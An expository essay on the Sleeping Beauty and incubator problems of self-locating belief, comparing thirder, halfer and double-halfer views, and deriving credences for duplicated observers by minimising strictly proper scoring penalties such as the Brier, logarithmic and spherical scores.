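# Deriving credences for duplicated agents from precommitment and proper scoring rules

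## Credence, duplicates and the Sleeping Beauty problem

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 1/2 in rain. The rules of probability constrain how a person's credences fit together and how they should change with new evidence, but those rules were built for a single believer who does not lose track of who they are or what time it is. Philosophers disagree about what to do when the believer may have duplicates, meaning several people, or several awakenings of one person, who all have the same evidence. One approach replaces the question of what to believe with a choice the agent makes before any duplication happens. The agent picks the number that every duplicate will report, so as to minimize the expected penalty for inaccuracy.

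Most of the discussion runs through one story.

### Beauty and the incubator

Adam Elga (2000) presented the problem to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, roughly as follows. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, that is her only awakening. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole plan in advance, and the two awakenings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

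On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is uncontroversially 1/2. She uses it to make choices by expected utility, multiplying the value of each outcome by her credence in it and adding the results. If each extra pound is worth the same to her, a ticket that pays £1 on tails is worth 1/2 × £1 + 1/2 × £0 = 50p, so she should buy it at 40p but not at 60p.

When Beauty wakes, she does not know how the coin landed or what day it is. Learning that it landed tails would settle only the first question, because after tails she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. Beliefs about what day it is are self-locating, meaning they concern the believer's own position in the world rather than what the world itself is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates them with John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read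 his own biography and a detailed account of the building and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor.

Self-locating beliefs are a problem for conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences. Under this rule, an agent rules out whatever the new evidence excludes and rescales the rest, so a claim that becomes certain stays certain. But a person who is rightly certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should give up that certainty by noon. Most writers on the subject now agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented, but they have not agreed on how.

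The problem can arise without amnesia. In Nick Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it lands tails, the machine makes the same room and also a second one, whose occupant has a white beard. Bostrom's original has heads and tails the other way round; they are switched here to match Beauty's story. The rooms are dark, everybody knows the set-up, and you find yourself in one of them. Having a black beard corresponds to waking on Monday, because there is a black-bearded man and a Monday awakening however the coin lands. Beauty exists on Sunday and can plan for her awakenings, whereas nobody exists before the incubator starts, a difference that matters later.

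### Thirders, halfers and double-halfers

Thirders hold that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. Elga argues that if Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and a fair coin still to be tossed has an even chance of heads. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

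Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, argued that Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and her credence should not change. He accepted that if the researchers then tell her it is Monday, which rules out one of the two tails possibilities, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has yet tossed the coin. Many people find this consequence hard to accept.

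Double-halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom (2006) argues for this view in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* by testing the thirder and halfer positions on an extreme case, in which tails brings a million further awakenings instead of one. The thirder must then wake with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads, and so be startlingly confident that a fair coin will land tails. The halfer must be just as confident of heads on learning that it is Monday. Bostrom keeps the credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day by treating the Beauty who knows that it is Monday as a different stage of the person from the Beauty who does not. She learns that she is one of the informed stages, but her earlier credences were divided among uninformed stages only, so they do not determine what her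 credence should be now.

Thirders must also explain why Beauty should not adopt a credence of 1/3 in heads on Sunday, since she knows she will have that credence when she wakes and expects neither new information about the world nor any lapse of reason before her first awakening. Elga replies that once she wakes, what day it is becomes relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is then 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday. Weighting these by her credences in the two days gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

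Most published positions are thirder, as Ackermans (2026) notes in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, but the debate continues. Ackermans adds a lucid dream on each day, before the point when Beauty might be woken. While dreaming, she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday and has no evidence about the coin, so she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin a credence of 1/4. Being woken rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and conditionalizing on the remaining three gives heads a credence of 1/3. A halfer can still object that a Beauty who reasons in her dreams is in a different situation from the original Beauty, and Ackermans spends much of the paper on that objection.

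### Two rules for reasoning about who one might be

The thirder and halfer answers each apply a general rule. Armstrong (2017) states these rules as follows in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer starts with the probability of each world, meaning each whole course of events, as judged from outside the duplication. Within each world, the observer then reasons as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist there. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, heads has probability 1/2, all of which goes to Monday. Tails also has probability 1/2, divided into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday, so the total credence in Monday is 3/4.

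Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as if picked at random from all the observers in all the worlds still possible. The three awakenings each occur in a world of probability 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Heads therefore gets 1/3 and Monday gets 2/3.

| View | Heads, on waking | Monday, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (SIA) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
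| Halfer (SSA) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The same numbers carry over to the incubator, with "I have a black beard" in place of "it is Monday".

SSA needs one further choice, the reference class: which observers count as the ones you might have been? In Beauty's case it is enough to count her own awakenings, but adding bystanders changes the answer. SIA gives the same result for any class that includes everyone in your evidential position. Its difficulty lies elsewhere. Bostrom imagines physicists with two equally supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the more populous theory is already about a trillion times likelier. (Readers of Bostrom's earlier book should know that "SIA" there means only the principle that one's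 existence favours worlds with many observers; Armstrong's SIA is that principle and SSA combined.)

### Right how often?

Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter, because Beauty's success rate can correctly be counted per experiment or per awakening, and the two rates differ. Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times. About 500 tosses land heads and produce 500 awakenings, while the other 500 land tails and produce 1,000. If Beauty says "heads" every time she wakes, she is right in 500 of 1,000 experiments, which is a half, and at 500 of 1,500 awakenings, which is a third.

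Thirders argue that a third of awakenings are heads-awakenings in the long run, so Beauty's credence in heads on any one awakening should be 1/3, even if the experiment happens only once. Elga mentions this argument before giving a different one. The step from the long run to a single experiment is open to question. Bostrom agrees that Beauty should have a credence close to 1/3 if she goes through very many runs and cannot tell which one she is in, but on his view the credence starts at 1/2 for one run and approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. With two runs, there are four equally likely sequences of tosses, and Beauty divides the 1/4 for each sequence evenly among its awakenings. Two heads contribute 1/4 to her credence in heads, each of the mixed sequences contributes 1/12, and two tails contribute nothing, for a total of 5/12. If Bostrom is right, a double-halfer can accept the long-run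 frequency and keep their view of the single case.

Calibration does not settle a duplicated agent's credence either. A person with a credence of 1/2 in each of many claims expects to be wrong about half of them, but Armstrong asks whether that means half the times they make an estimate or half the trials. For ordinary believers the two are the same. *Anthropics* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a driver in a dark tunnel who hears on the radio that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. The chance of being in the left lane is 1% however one frames the question. The two measures differ if a coin decides how many people will exist in the tunnel, one on heads and 99 on tails. Of all the people who might be there, 1% are in a heads world, yet heads comes up in half the worlds. A person who says "tails" may want most copies to be right or want the copies to be right in most worlds,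 and these aims now differ.

I'd resist the conclusion that one count must be a mistake.

 Nothing in the arithmetic favours either of them, and a method for assigning credences to duplicates has to state openly which one it uses.

### A credence as the best report

The proposal starts from ordinary forecasting, in which a forecaster reports a probability of rain and receives a penalty that depends on the report and the weather. A common choice of penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. The penalty for reporting 0.8 is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. One can therefore define a credence as the report that minimises the expected penalty.

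For duplicates, the definition needs a policy, a rule set in advance for what to report given each possible body of evidence. Beauty can choose her policy on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the probability of heads is 1/2. Her awakenings share the same evidence, so the policy gives the same number for all of them. Sunday is also the right time to choose because, as Armstrong points out, Beauty on Monday cannot commit her Tuesday self, who will not remember the commitment.

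Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, applied the Brier score to the Sleeping Beauty problem and to a version in which God creates a second Beauty on tails. Armstrong (2018), in *Anthropics and Fermi*, used the scoring of duplicates to give an explicit account of what their probabilities are. The paper asks what we should expect to see when we look at the stars if there may be two identical copies of us, only one of whom will find a civilisation in their galaxy. Armstrong scores the copies' estimates and combines the scores within each universe. Summing the scores leads to SIA-style probabilities, and averaging them leads to SSA-style ones.

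Armstrong wrote of rewards to maximise. With penalties to minimise, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose the score.** It must be strictly proper, or the best report may differ from the agent's credence even when there is only one agent.
2. **Fix the policy.** Assign one report to each body of evidence a duplicate could have. Beauty needs only a number *r*, her report of heads on waking.
3. **List the worlds and the duplicates in them.** Heads has a world probability of 1/2 and one awakening; tails has a world probability of 1/2 and two.
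4. **Combine the penalties within each world.** Under the Brier score the heads world yields (1 − *r*)². The tails world yields *r*² twice, which makes 2*r*² as a sum and *r*² as an average.
5. **Solve.** Weight each world's combined penalty by its world probability, add, and find the *r* that makes the total smallest.
6. **Check.** Confirm that nearby reports do worse, and that the same steps return the ordinary credence when nobody is duplicated.

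Thirders and halfers can agree on everything in the third step but disagree in the fourth about whether to use a sum or an average. The incubator case raises a difficulty earlier, at the second step, because the policy has to come from someone who does not yet exist.

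## Choosing a scoring rule and checking that it is strictly proper

The first step is to choose a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one of many, but some rules that look just as natural give forecasters a reason to misstate their credences.

### Brier's weather forecasts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Forecasters who know how they will be graded may forecast something other than what they expect in order to get a better grade. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it, and thought he could find one if they stated their forecasts as probabilities.

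Brier squared the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome for each possible kind of weather, added the squares, and averaged the totals over all the forecasts. If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, the two squares are equal, so Brier's total is double the score used here and runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* calls the single square the "half Brier" score and says it is now the more common choice for two outcomes.

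In Brier's example, a forecaster makes ten forecasts and it rains on three of the occasions. The forecaster's average penalty on the single-square scale was 0.095. Reporting 0.3 every time would have given an average of 0.21, and reporting 0.2 every time would have given 0.22. The forecaster earned the lower penalty by telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. Brier also warned that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

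Brier noted that a forecaster who repeats one number on every occasion gets the best score when that number is the actual frequency of rain. The proof for a single forecast is just as short.

### Proper and strictly proper

Let *p* be the forecaster's credence in a claim and *q* the credence they report. The expected penalty is *p* times the penalty for reporting *q* if the claim is true, plus 1 − *p* times the penalty for reporting *q* if it is false. A scoring rule is proper if, for every *p*, reporting *q* = *p* minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly proper if, for every *p*, this is the only report that does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952.

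The scoring rule needs to be strictly proper, not merely proper. Pruss's *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* points out that a rule that gives every report a penalty of 0 is proper, because no report does better than the honest one. But all reports do equally well under this rule, so it cannot pick out a credence.

For the Brier score the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

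Multiplying out, the two terms in *pq*² cancel and leave *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². This equals

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not contain *q*, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The first term is a square, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. Whatever the credence, the honest report is therefore the only one that minimizes the expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

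Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, all of it from the second term. Reporting 1 adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.20, and reporting 0.5 adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Small errors add very little to the penalty. Reporting 0.79 or 0.81 gives a total of 0.1601.

### Why the plain difference fails

It may seem simpler not to square the difference. If the penalty is just the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty is

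*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The expected penalty is a straight line as a function of *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. With a credence of 0.8, it is 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which is 0.32 for the honest report of 0.8 and only 0.20 for a report of 1. In general, forecasters do best to report 1 if their credence is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, as an exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) asks students to show. At exactly 1/2, every report has the same expected penalty. Under this rule, someone with the thirder's credence of 1/3 in heads should report 0.

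*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives a more striking example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A sensible person has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. That person is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the other two, for a total of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in all three colours is off by 1 on the colour drawn and by 0 on the others, for a total of 1. By the absolute measure, then, someone who is certain that no ball will be drawn is more accurate than the sensible person, whichever ball is drawn.

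The square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the usual formula for the distance between two points, rewards exaggeration just as the absolute difference does. With two outcomes and probabilities that add up to 1, it equals the absolute difference multiplied by √2.

### The logarithmic and spherical scores

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln *q* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave the truth a probability of 1 pays nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The expected penalty is

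−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative below *p* and positive above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until *q* reaches *p* and rises afterwards, which makes the logarithmic score strictly proper too. Subtracting the expected penalty of the honest report gives the excess cost of reporting *q*:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

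This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the squared distance, it changes if you swap the two distributions.

McCutcheon explains the penalty as missing information. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is the number of bits a forecaster still has to learn when the outcome arrives. A forecaster who gave rain a credence of 1/4 learns two bits if it rains, because the credence has to double twice to reach 1. If it stays dry, the forecaster learns only about 0.415 bits, because the credence in dry weather rises from 3/4 to 1.

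The spherical score divides the probability given to the truth by √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) and subtracts the result from 1. Two arrows from the origin, one to (*p*, 1 − *p*) and one to (*q*, 1 − *q*), show why it is strictly proper. The expected penalty is 1 minus the product of the first arrow's length and the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The forecaster's choice of *q* affects only the angle, and the penalty is smallest when the angle is zero, which happens only when *q* = *p*.

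The table gives the expected penalties for a forecaster with a credence of 0.8.

| Score | Report 0.5 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.8 | Report 0.9 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| Logarithmic | 0.693 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.545 | infinite |
| Spherical | 0.293 | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Absolute | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 0.200 |

In the first three rows, the score is lowest at the honest report, whereas the absolute score keeps falling as the report rises to 1. The strictly proper rules rank reports that miss the honest value differently. Reports of 0.7 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, but 0.7 is better under the logarithmic score and 0.9 is better under the spherical score.

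### Every strictly proper rule comes from a curve

There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, and one construction produces all of them. It starts from a strictly convex curve, which bends upwards throughout with no straight stretches, and so lies above each of its tangents except where they touch.

1. Draw a strictly convex curve *G* over the numbers from 0 to 1.
2. For a report *q*, draw the tangent to the curve at *q*.
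3. Find the height of the tangent at 1 and at 0.
4. Reverse the signs. The first height becomes the penalty if the claim is true, and the second becomes the penalty if it is false.

The Brier score comes from the curve *G*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*. At 0.8 the curve has a height of −0.16 and a slope of 0.6. The tangent there reaches −0.04 at 1 and −0.64 at 0, so the penalties are 0.04 and 0.64, which equal the squared differences (1 − 0.8)² and (0 − 0.8)².

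A forecaster with credence *p* minimizes the expected penalty by reporting *p*. Each possible report has its own tangent to the curve. Because a tangent is a straight line, weighting its heights at 1 and 0 by *p* and 1 − *p* gives its height at *p*. The expected penalty is that height with its sign reversed, so the best report is the one whose tangent is highest at *p*. No tangent rises above the curve, and only the one drawn at *p* touches it there. For a credence of 0.8, the tangents drawn at 0.8, 1 and 0.5 have heights of −0.16, −0.20 and −0.25 at 0.8, so the expected Brier penalties for those reports are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.25.

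Reporting *q* when your credence is *p* raises your expected penalty by the vertical gap at *p* between the curve and its tangent at *q*. For the Brier curve, this gap is (*q* − *p*)². The logarithmic score comes from the curve *x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*), for which the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the spherical score comes from √(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) − 1.

The argument also works in reverse, from a scoring rule to a convex curve. Under any scoring rule, the expected penalty of a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's credence. If we reverse the signs and take the highest line at each credence, we get a convex curve, because the upper boundary of a set of straight lines never bends downwards. If the rule is proper, the line for each report touches the curve at the matching credence, and if the rule is strictly proper, the line touches the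 curve only there.

Several authors contributed to the full result. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that his 1956 paper addressed how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his actual probabilities. That paper characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes, but the mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in the two-outcome case. In 1971 Leonard Savage made proper scores part of the foundations of subjective probability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used the theory of convex functions to extend McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the complete version to Gneiting and Raftery, published in 2007. Their version covers the two-outcome case that Beauty's coin needs. It allows curves with corners, where any line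 that touches the curve from below can serve as a tangent, and it allows an infinite penalty only for giving a probability of 0 to something that then happens.

The construction also shows how a rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster is penalized 1 point if the outcome they called more likely fails to happen, and nothing otherwise. The matching curve is V-shaped, with its corner at 1/2. Each arm of the V is straight and so has the same tangent at every point, which means that with a credence of 0.8, all reports above 1/2 have the same expected penalty.

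Multiplying both penalties by the same positive number, or adding an amount that does not depend on the report, does not change the best report. Doubling only the penalty for a false claim does change it, and summing Beauty's penalties does this to her report of heads.

Whether a score is strictly proper also depends on when the agent is scored. In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) considers an agent whose score depends on the credence they will have after further evidence arrives. This score is proper if the original one was, but in general it is no longer strictly proper. Suppose someone will show the agent the coin before the scoring. Any agent who started with a credence between 0 and 1 will then be certain of the truth and receive no penalty, so all these starting credences lead to the same score. Beauty's score must therefore depend on the credence she reports when she wakes,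 before anyone tells her about the coin. Pruss also shows that adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper total, so scoring an agent both before and after the evidence arrives restores strict propriety.

### A score as a sum of decisions

Strict propriety can look like a condition chosen to get the right answer, and Levinstein raises this objection against philosophers who treat accuracy as valuable in itself. Nearly all their arguments need strictly proper scores, including the argument that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. But the idea of closeness to the truth does not obviously rule out scoring by the absolute difference between credence and truth value, which is not strictly proper. Levinstein defends strict propriety on practical grounds. People act on their credences, and a strictly proper score measures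 how much they should expect to lose by acting on the wrong ones.

In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 in the rain and 2 in dry weather. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 in the rain and nothing in dry weather. With a credence of *x* in rain, she expects to lose 2 − *x* by taking it and 4*x* by leaving it, so she should take it if *x* is above 2/5. In the rain, she loses 3 more by leaving it than by taking it. In dry weather, she loses 2 more by taking it than by leaving it. Dividing these extra losses by their sum, 5, gives 3/5 and 2/5.

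Any choice between two actions whose merits depend on one claim can be described by a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. The agent should act as if the claim is true when their credence is above *t*. The loss is *t* for wrongly acting as if the claim is true and 1 − *t* for wrongly acting as if it is false, with both multiplied by the same factor for how much is at stake. For Alice, *t* is 2/5.

One such decision already defines a proper score: the penalty for a report is the loss from acting on it. The score is not strictly proper, because Alice would do the same thing with a credence of 0.5 as with one of 0.9. But suppose she does not yet know which decision she will face. She can give each threshold a weight *m*(*t*), which reflects both how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake, and then add up the losses:

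- If the claim is true, she goes wrong at every threshold above her report *q*, and her penalty is the integral of (1 − *t*)*m*(*t*) from *q* to 1.
- If it is false, she goes wrong at every threshold below *q*, and her penalty is the integral of *t* *m*(*t*) from 0 to *q*.

The theorem comes from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Any choice of weights gives a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. Conversely, every proper score comes from a choice of weights, apart from some technical exceptions.

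The uniform weight *m*(*t*) = 1 gives half the Brier score. The penalty if the claim is true is the integral of 1 − *t* from *q* to 1, which is (1 − *q*)²/2. The penalty if it is false is the integral of *t* from 0 to *q*, which is *q*²/2. Setting *m*(*t*) = 2 gives the Brier score itself.

The same approach explains why a dishonest report increases expected loss. An agent with credence *p* who acts on a report of *q* chooses differently only at thresholds *t* between *p* and *q*. At such a threshold, the two actions have expected losses of *p*(1 − *t*) and (1 − *p*)*t*, which differ by the distance between *p* and *t*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, integrating this distance over the thresholds between them gives 0.3²/2 = 0.045, half of the 0.09 that the misreport adds to the expected Brier score. An agent who expects to face only thresholds outside that range expects no extra loss from the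 misreport.

Levinstein describes a bet in which an agent's expected loss equals their Brier score. A ticket pays £2 if a claim is true, and its price will be chosen at random between £0 and £2. An agent with credence *q* in the claim will buy the ticket if it costs less than £2*q*. Compared with someone who knows whether the claim is true, the agent's expected loss is £(1 − *q*)² if it is true and £*q*² if it is false.

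Other scores weight the thresholds differently. The weight at each threshold equals the second derivative of the convex curve, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. For the logarithmic score the weight is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). It is 4 at a threshold of 1/2 and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, so this score suits someone whose important decisions depend on very small or very large probabilities. For the spherical score the weight is 1/(2*t*² − 2*t* + 1)^(3/2), which is about 2.8 at 1/2 and falls to 1 at either end. These weights explain the disagreement in the table. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 makes wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8 if they report 0.7, and between 0.8 and 0.9 if they report 0.9. The spherical score gives more weight to the first range because it is closer to the middle.

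On this view, no single score is right for everyone. Levinstein compares a credence of 0.01 that his house will burn down with one of 0.0001. The difference would change how much he pays for insurance, so his losses look roughly logarithmic near zero. But he would act the same way whether his credence was one in a million or one in ten million, so the logarithmic score no longer fits for credences that small. For rain, where most decisions depend on whether it is more likely than not, he thinks the spherical score is a good approximation.

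Levinstein assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that neither the agent's actions nor their credences affect whether the claim is true. Beauty's case meets the second condition because her report does not affect the coin. But the theorem adds up the decisions of one agent in one position, so it does not settle whether to count the loss once or twice if Beauty makes the same choice on Monday and Tuesday.

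### Does it matter which strictly proper rule one uses?

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the same credence, because the expected penalty is lowest at the same report whichever rule is used. This remains true when several duplicates share a report, since their combined expected penalty is still a weighted mixture of the same two penalties, and the weights determine where the minimum lies. The choice of rule matters when comparing suboptimal reports or ranking forecasters by their results.

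The Brier and spherical penalties never exceed 1 for a single claim, while the logarithmic penalty can be infinite. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill, who proved an important result in favour of the logarithmic score in 1966, still asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that the rule treats calling a very improbable thing impossible as "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon accepts the description but defends the penalty, because someone whose credence in a true claim is really zero would go on taking and losing bets against it forever. The penalty is much smaller for anyone who leaves a little room for doubt. When an event with a reported probability of one in a trillion happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits.

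Selten also thought the logarithmic score too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since people seldom have good grounds for saying 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. If the event happens, the penalties for those two reports differ by about 11.5 under the natural-logarithm score and about 0.00002 under the Brier score. McCutcheon answers that the difference hardly matters on average if the small probability is at all realistic. This holds for a single claim, since a forecaster with a credence of 10⁻⁵ who reports 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 0.0001 to the expected logarithmic penalty. But with a credence of 0.01, reporting 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds about 2.25 to that penalty, compared with 0.0001 under the Brier score. The two rules assign very different penalties to a slight error in Beauty's credence in Bostrom's version with a million extra awakenings, though the same report is best under both.

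The rules also differ in a way that matters only when there are three or more outcomes. The logarithmic penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier and spherical penalties also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. Forecaster A gave the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and forecaster B gave them 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. A does better under the logarithmic score because A gave the actual outcome a higher probability. But B does better under the spherical score and under Brier's sum of squares, where A's penalty is 0.50 and B's is about 0.45.

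Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that with three or more outcomes the logarithmic score, up to a constant factor, is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the truth. Let *f*(*x*) be the penalty when that probability is *x*. For the honest report to be best, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected penalty unchanged to first order, so *p*₁*f*′(*p*₁) = *p*₂*f*′(*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the forecaster's credences in the two outcomes and *f*′ is the slope of *f*. Since this must hold for all such pairs, *x* *f*′(*x*) is constant, and *f* is a multiple of the logarithm. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without the smoothness condition. With only two outcomes, other proper rules also depend solely on the probability given to the truth, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the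 other.

McCutcheon thinks this property is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. In his example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy divides the rest into 0.1 for tails followed by a six and 0.2 for tails followed by another number, and Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Under Brier's sum of squares, Amy's penalty is still larger than Beatrice's, 0.14 compared with 0.135, because she divided the probability of tails less evenly.

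Gneiting and Raftery report that some atmospheric scientists prefer scores that also depend on the probabilities given to other outcomes, with credit for placing probability close to the value that occurred. This makes sense for temperatures. The Brier score is symmetric, in that the expected loss from reporting *q* instead of a credence of *p* is the same as that from reporting *p* instead of a credence of *q*. Savage showed that with two outcomes only quadratic scores have this property.

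In practice the rules rank people in much the same order. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel 2007) examined five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The students' rankings by total score under the quadratic rule (another form of Brier's) and the logarithmic rule had a correlation of 0.991. On individual questions the correlation fell as low as 0.906. An earlier study of stock-price forecasts, cited by Bickel, found correlations between 0.768 and 0.938 in separate sessions.

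Beauty's reported credence in heads involves only two outcomes, so the dispute over the remaining probability does not affect it. The dispute would arise if she had to divide her credence among heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday.

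## Deriving credences and updating from a policy fixed in advance

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper assumes that a forecaster has credence *p* and shows that the best report is *p*. In *Theory of Probability* (1974), Bruno de Finetti instead used the score to define probability. He supposed that you must choose a number for a claim and will incur a penalty proportional to that number's Brier score. He defined your probability for the claim as the number you choose.

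This definition doesn't require you to calculate an expected penalty. De Finetti required only that you not choose one set of numbers when another would certainly give you a smaller penalty. He called choices that meet this condition coherent and showed that they obey the axioms of probability.

### Why the reports must be probabilities

Suppose someone reports 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. If it rains, the two penalties are 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52. If it stays dry, the two penalties swap and the total is the same. Reporting 0.5 for each would give a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, which is 0.02 lower.

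The same repair works for any pair of reports that do not add up to 1. If they add up to 1 + *e*, lowering each of them by *e*/2 saves exactly *e*²/2, whether or not the claim is true. (If the sum is less than 1, *e* is negative and the reports go up instead.)

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* in which one claim entails another. The narrower claim could be that it will rain heavily, and the wider one that it will rain at all. One forecaster reports 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for rain. Another reports 0.95 and 0.55, which breaks the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than something it entails.

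| Weather | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Light rain | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Dry | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The rival set of reports has a higher total penalty in every row. One set of reports dominates another when its total penalty is lower in every possible case, as it is here.

The general theorem covers any finite list of claims and any continuous, strictly proper score, with the penalties summed over the list. If a set of reports agrees with some probability distribution, no other set does at least as well in every possible case. If a set agrees with no probability distribution, some set that does agree with one dominates it.

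The proof represents a set of reports as a point in space, with one coordinate for each claim, and each possible world as a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. De Finetti showed that the coherent reports are exactly the weighted averages of the world points. For rain and no rain, they form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If a set of reports lies outside this region, moving it to the nearest point in the region reduces its squared distance to every world point by at least the square of the distance moved, by Pythagoras' theorem. For the move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the reduction found above. For other strictly proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the gap between a convex curve and its tangent, and get an inequality of the same form.

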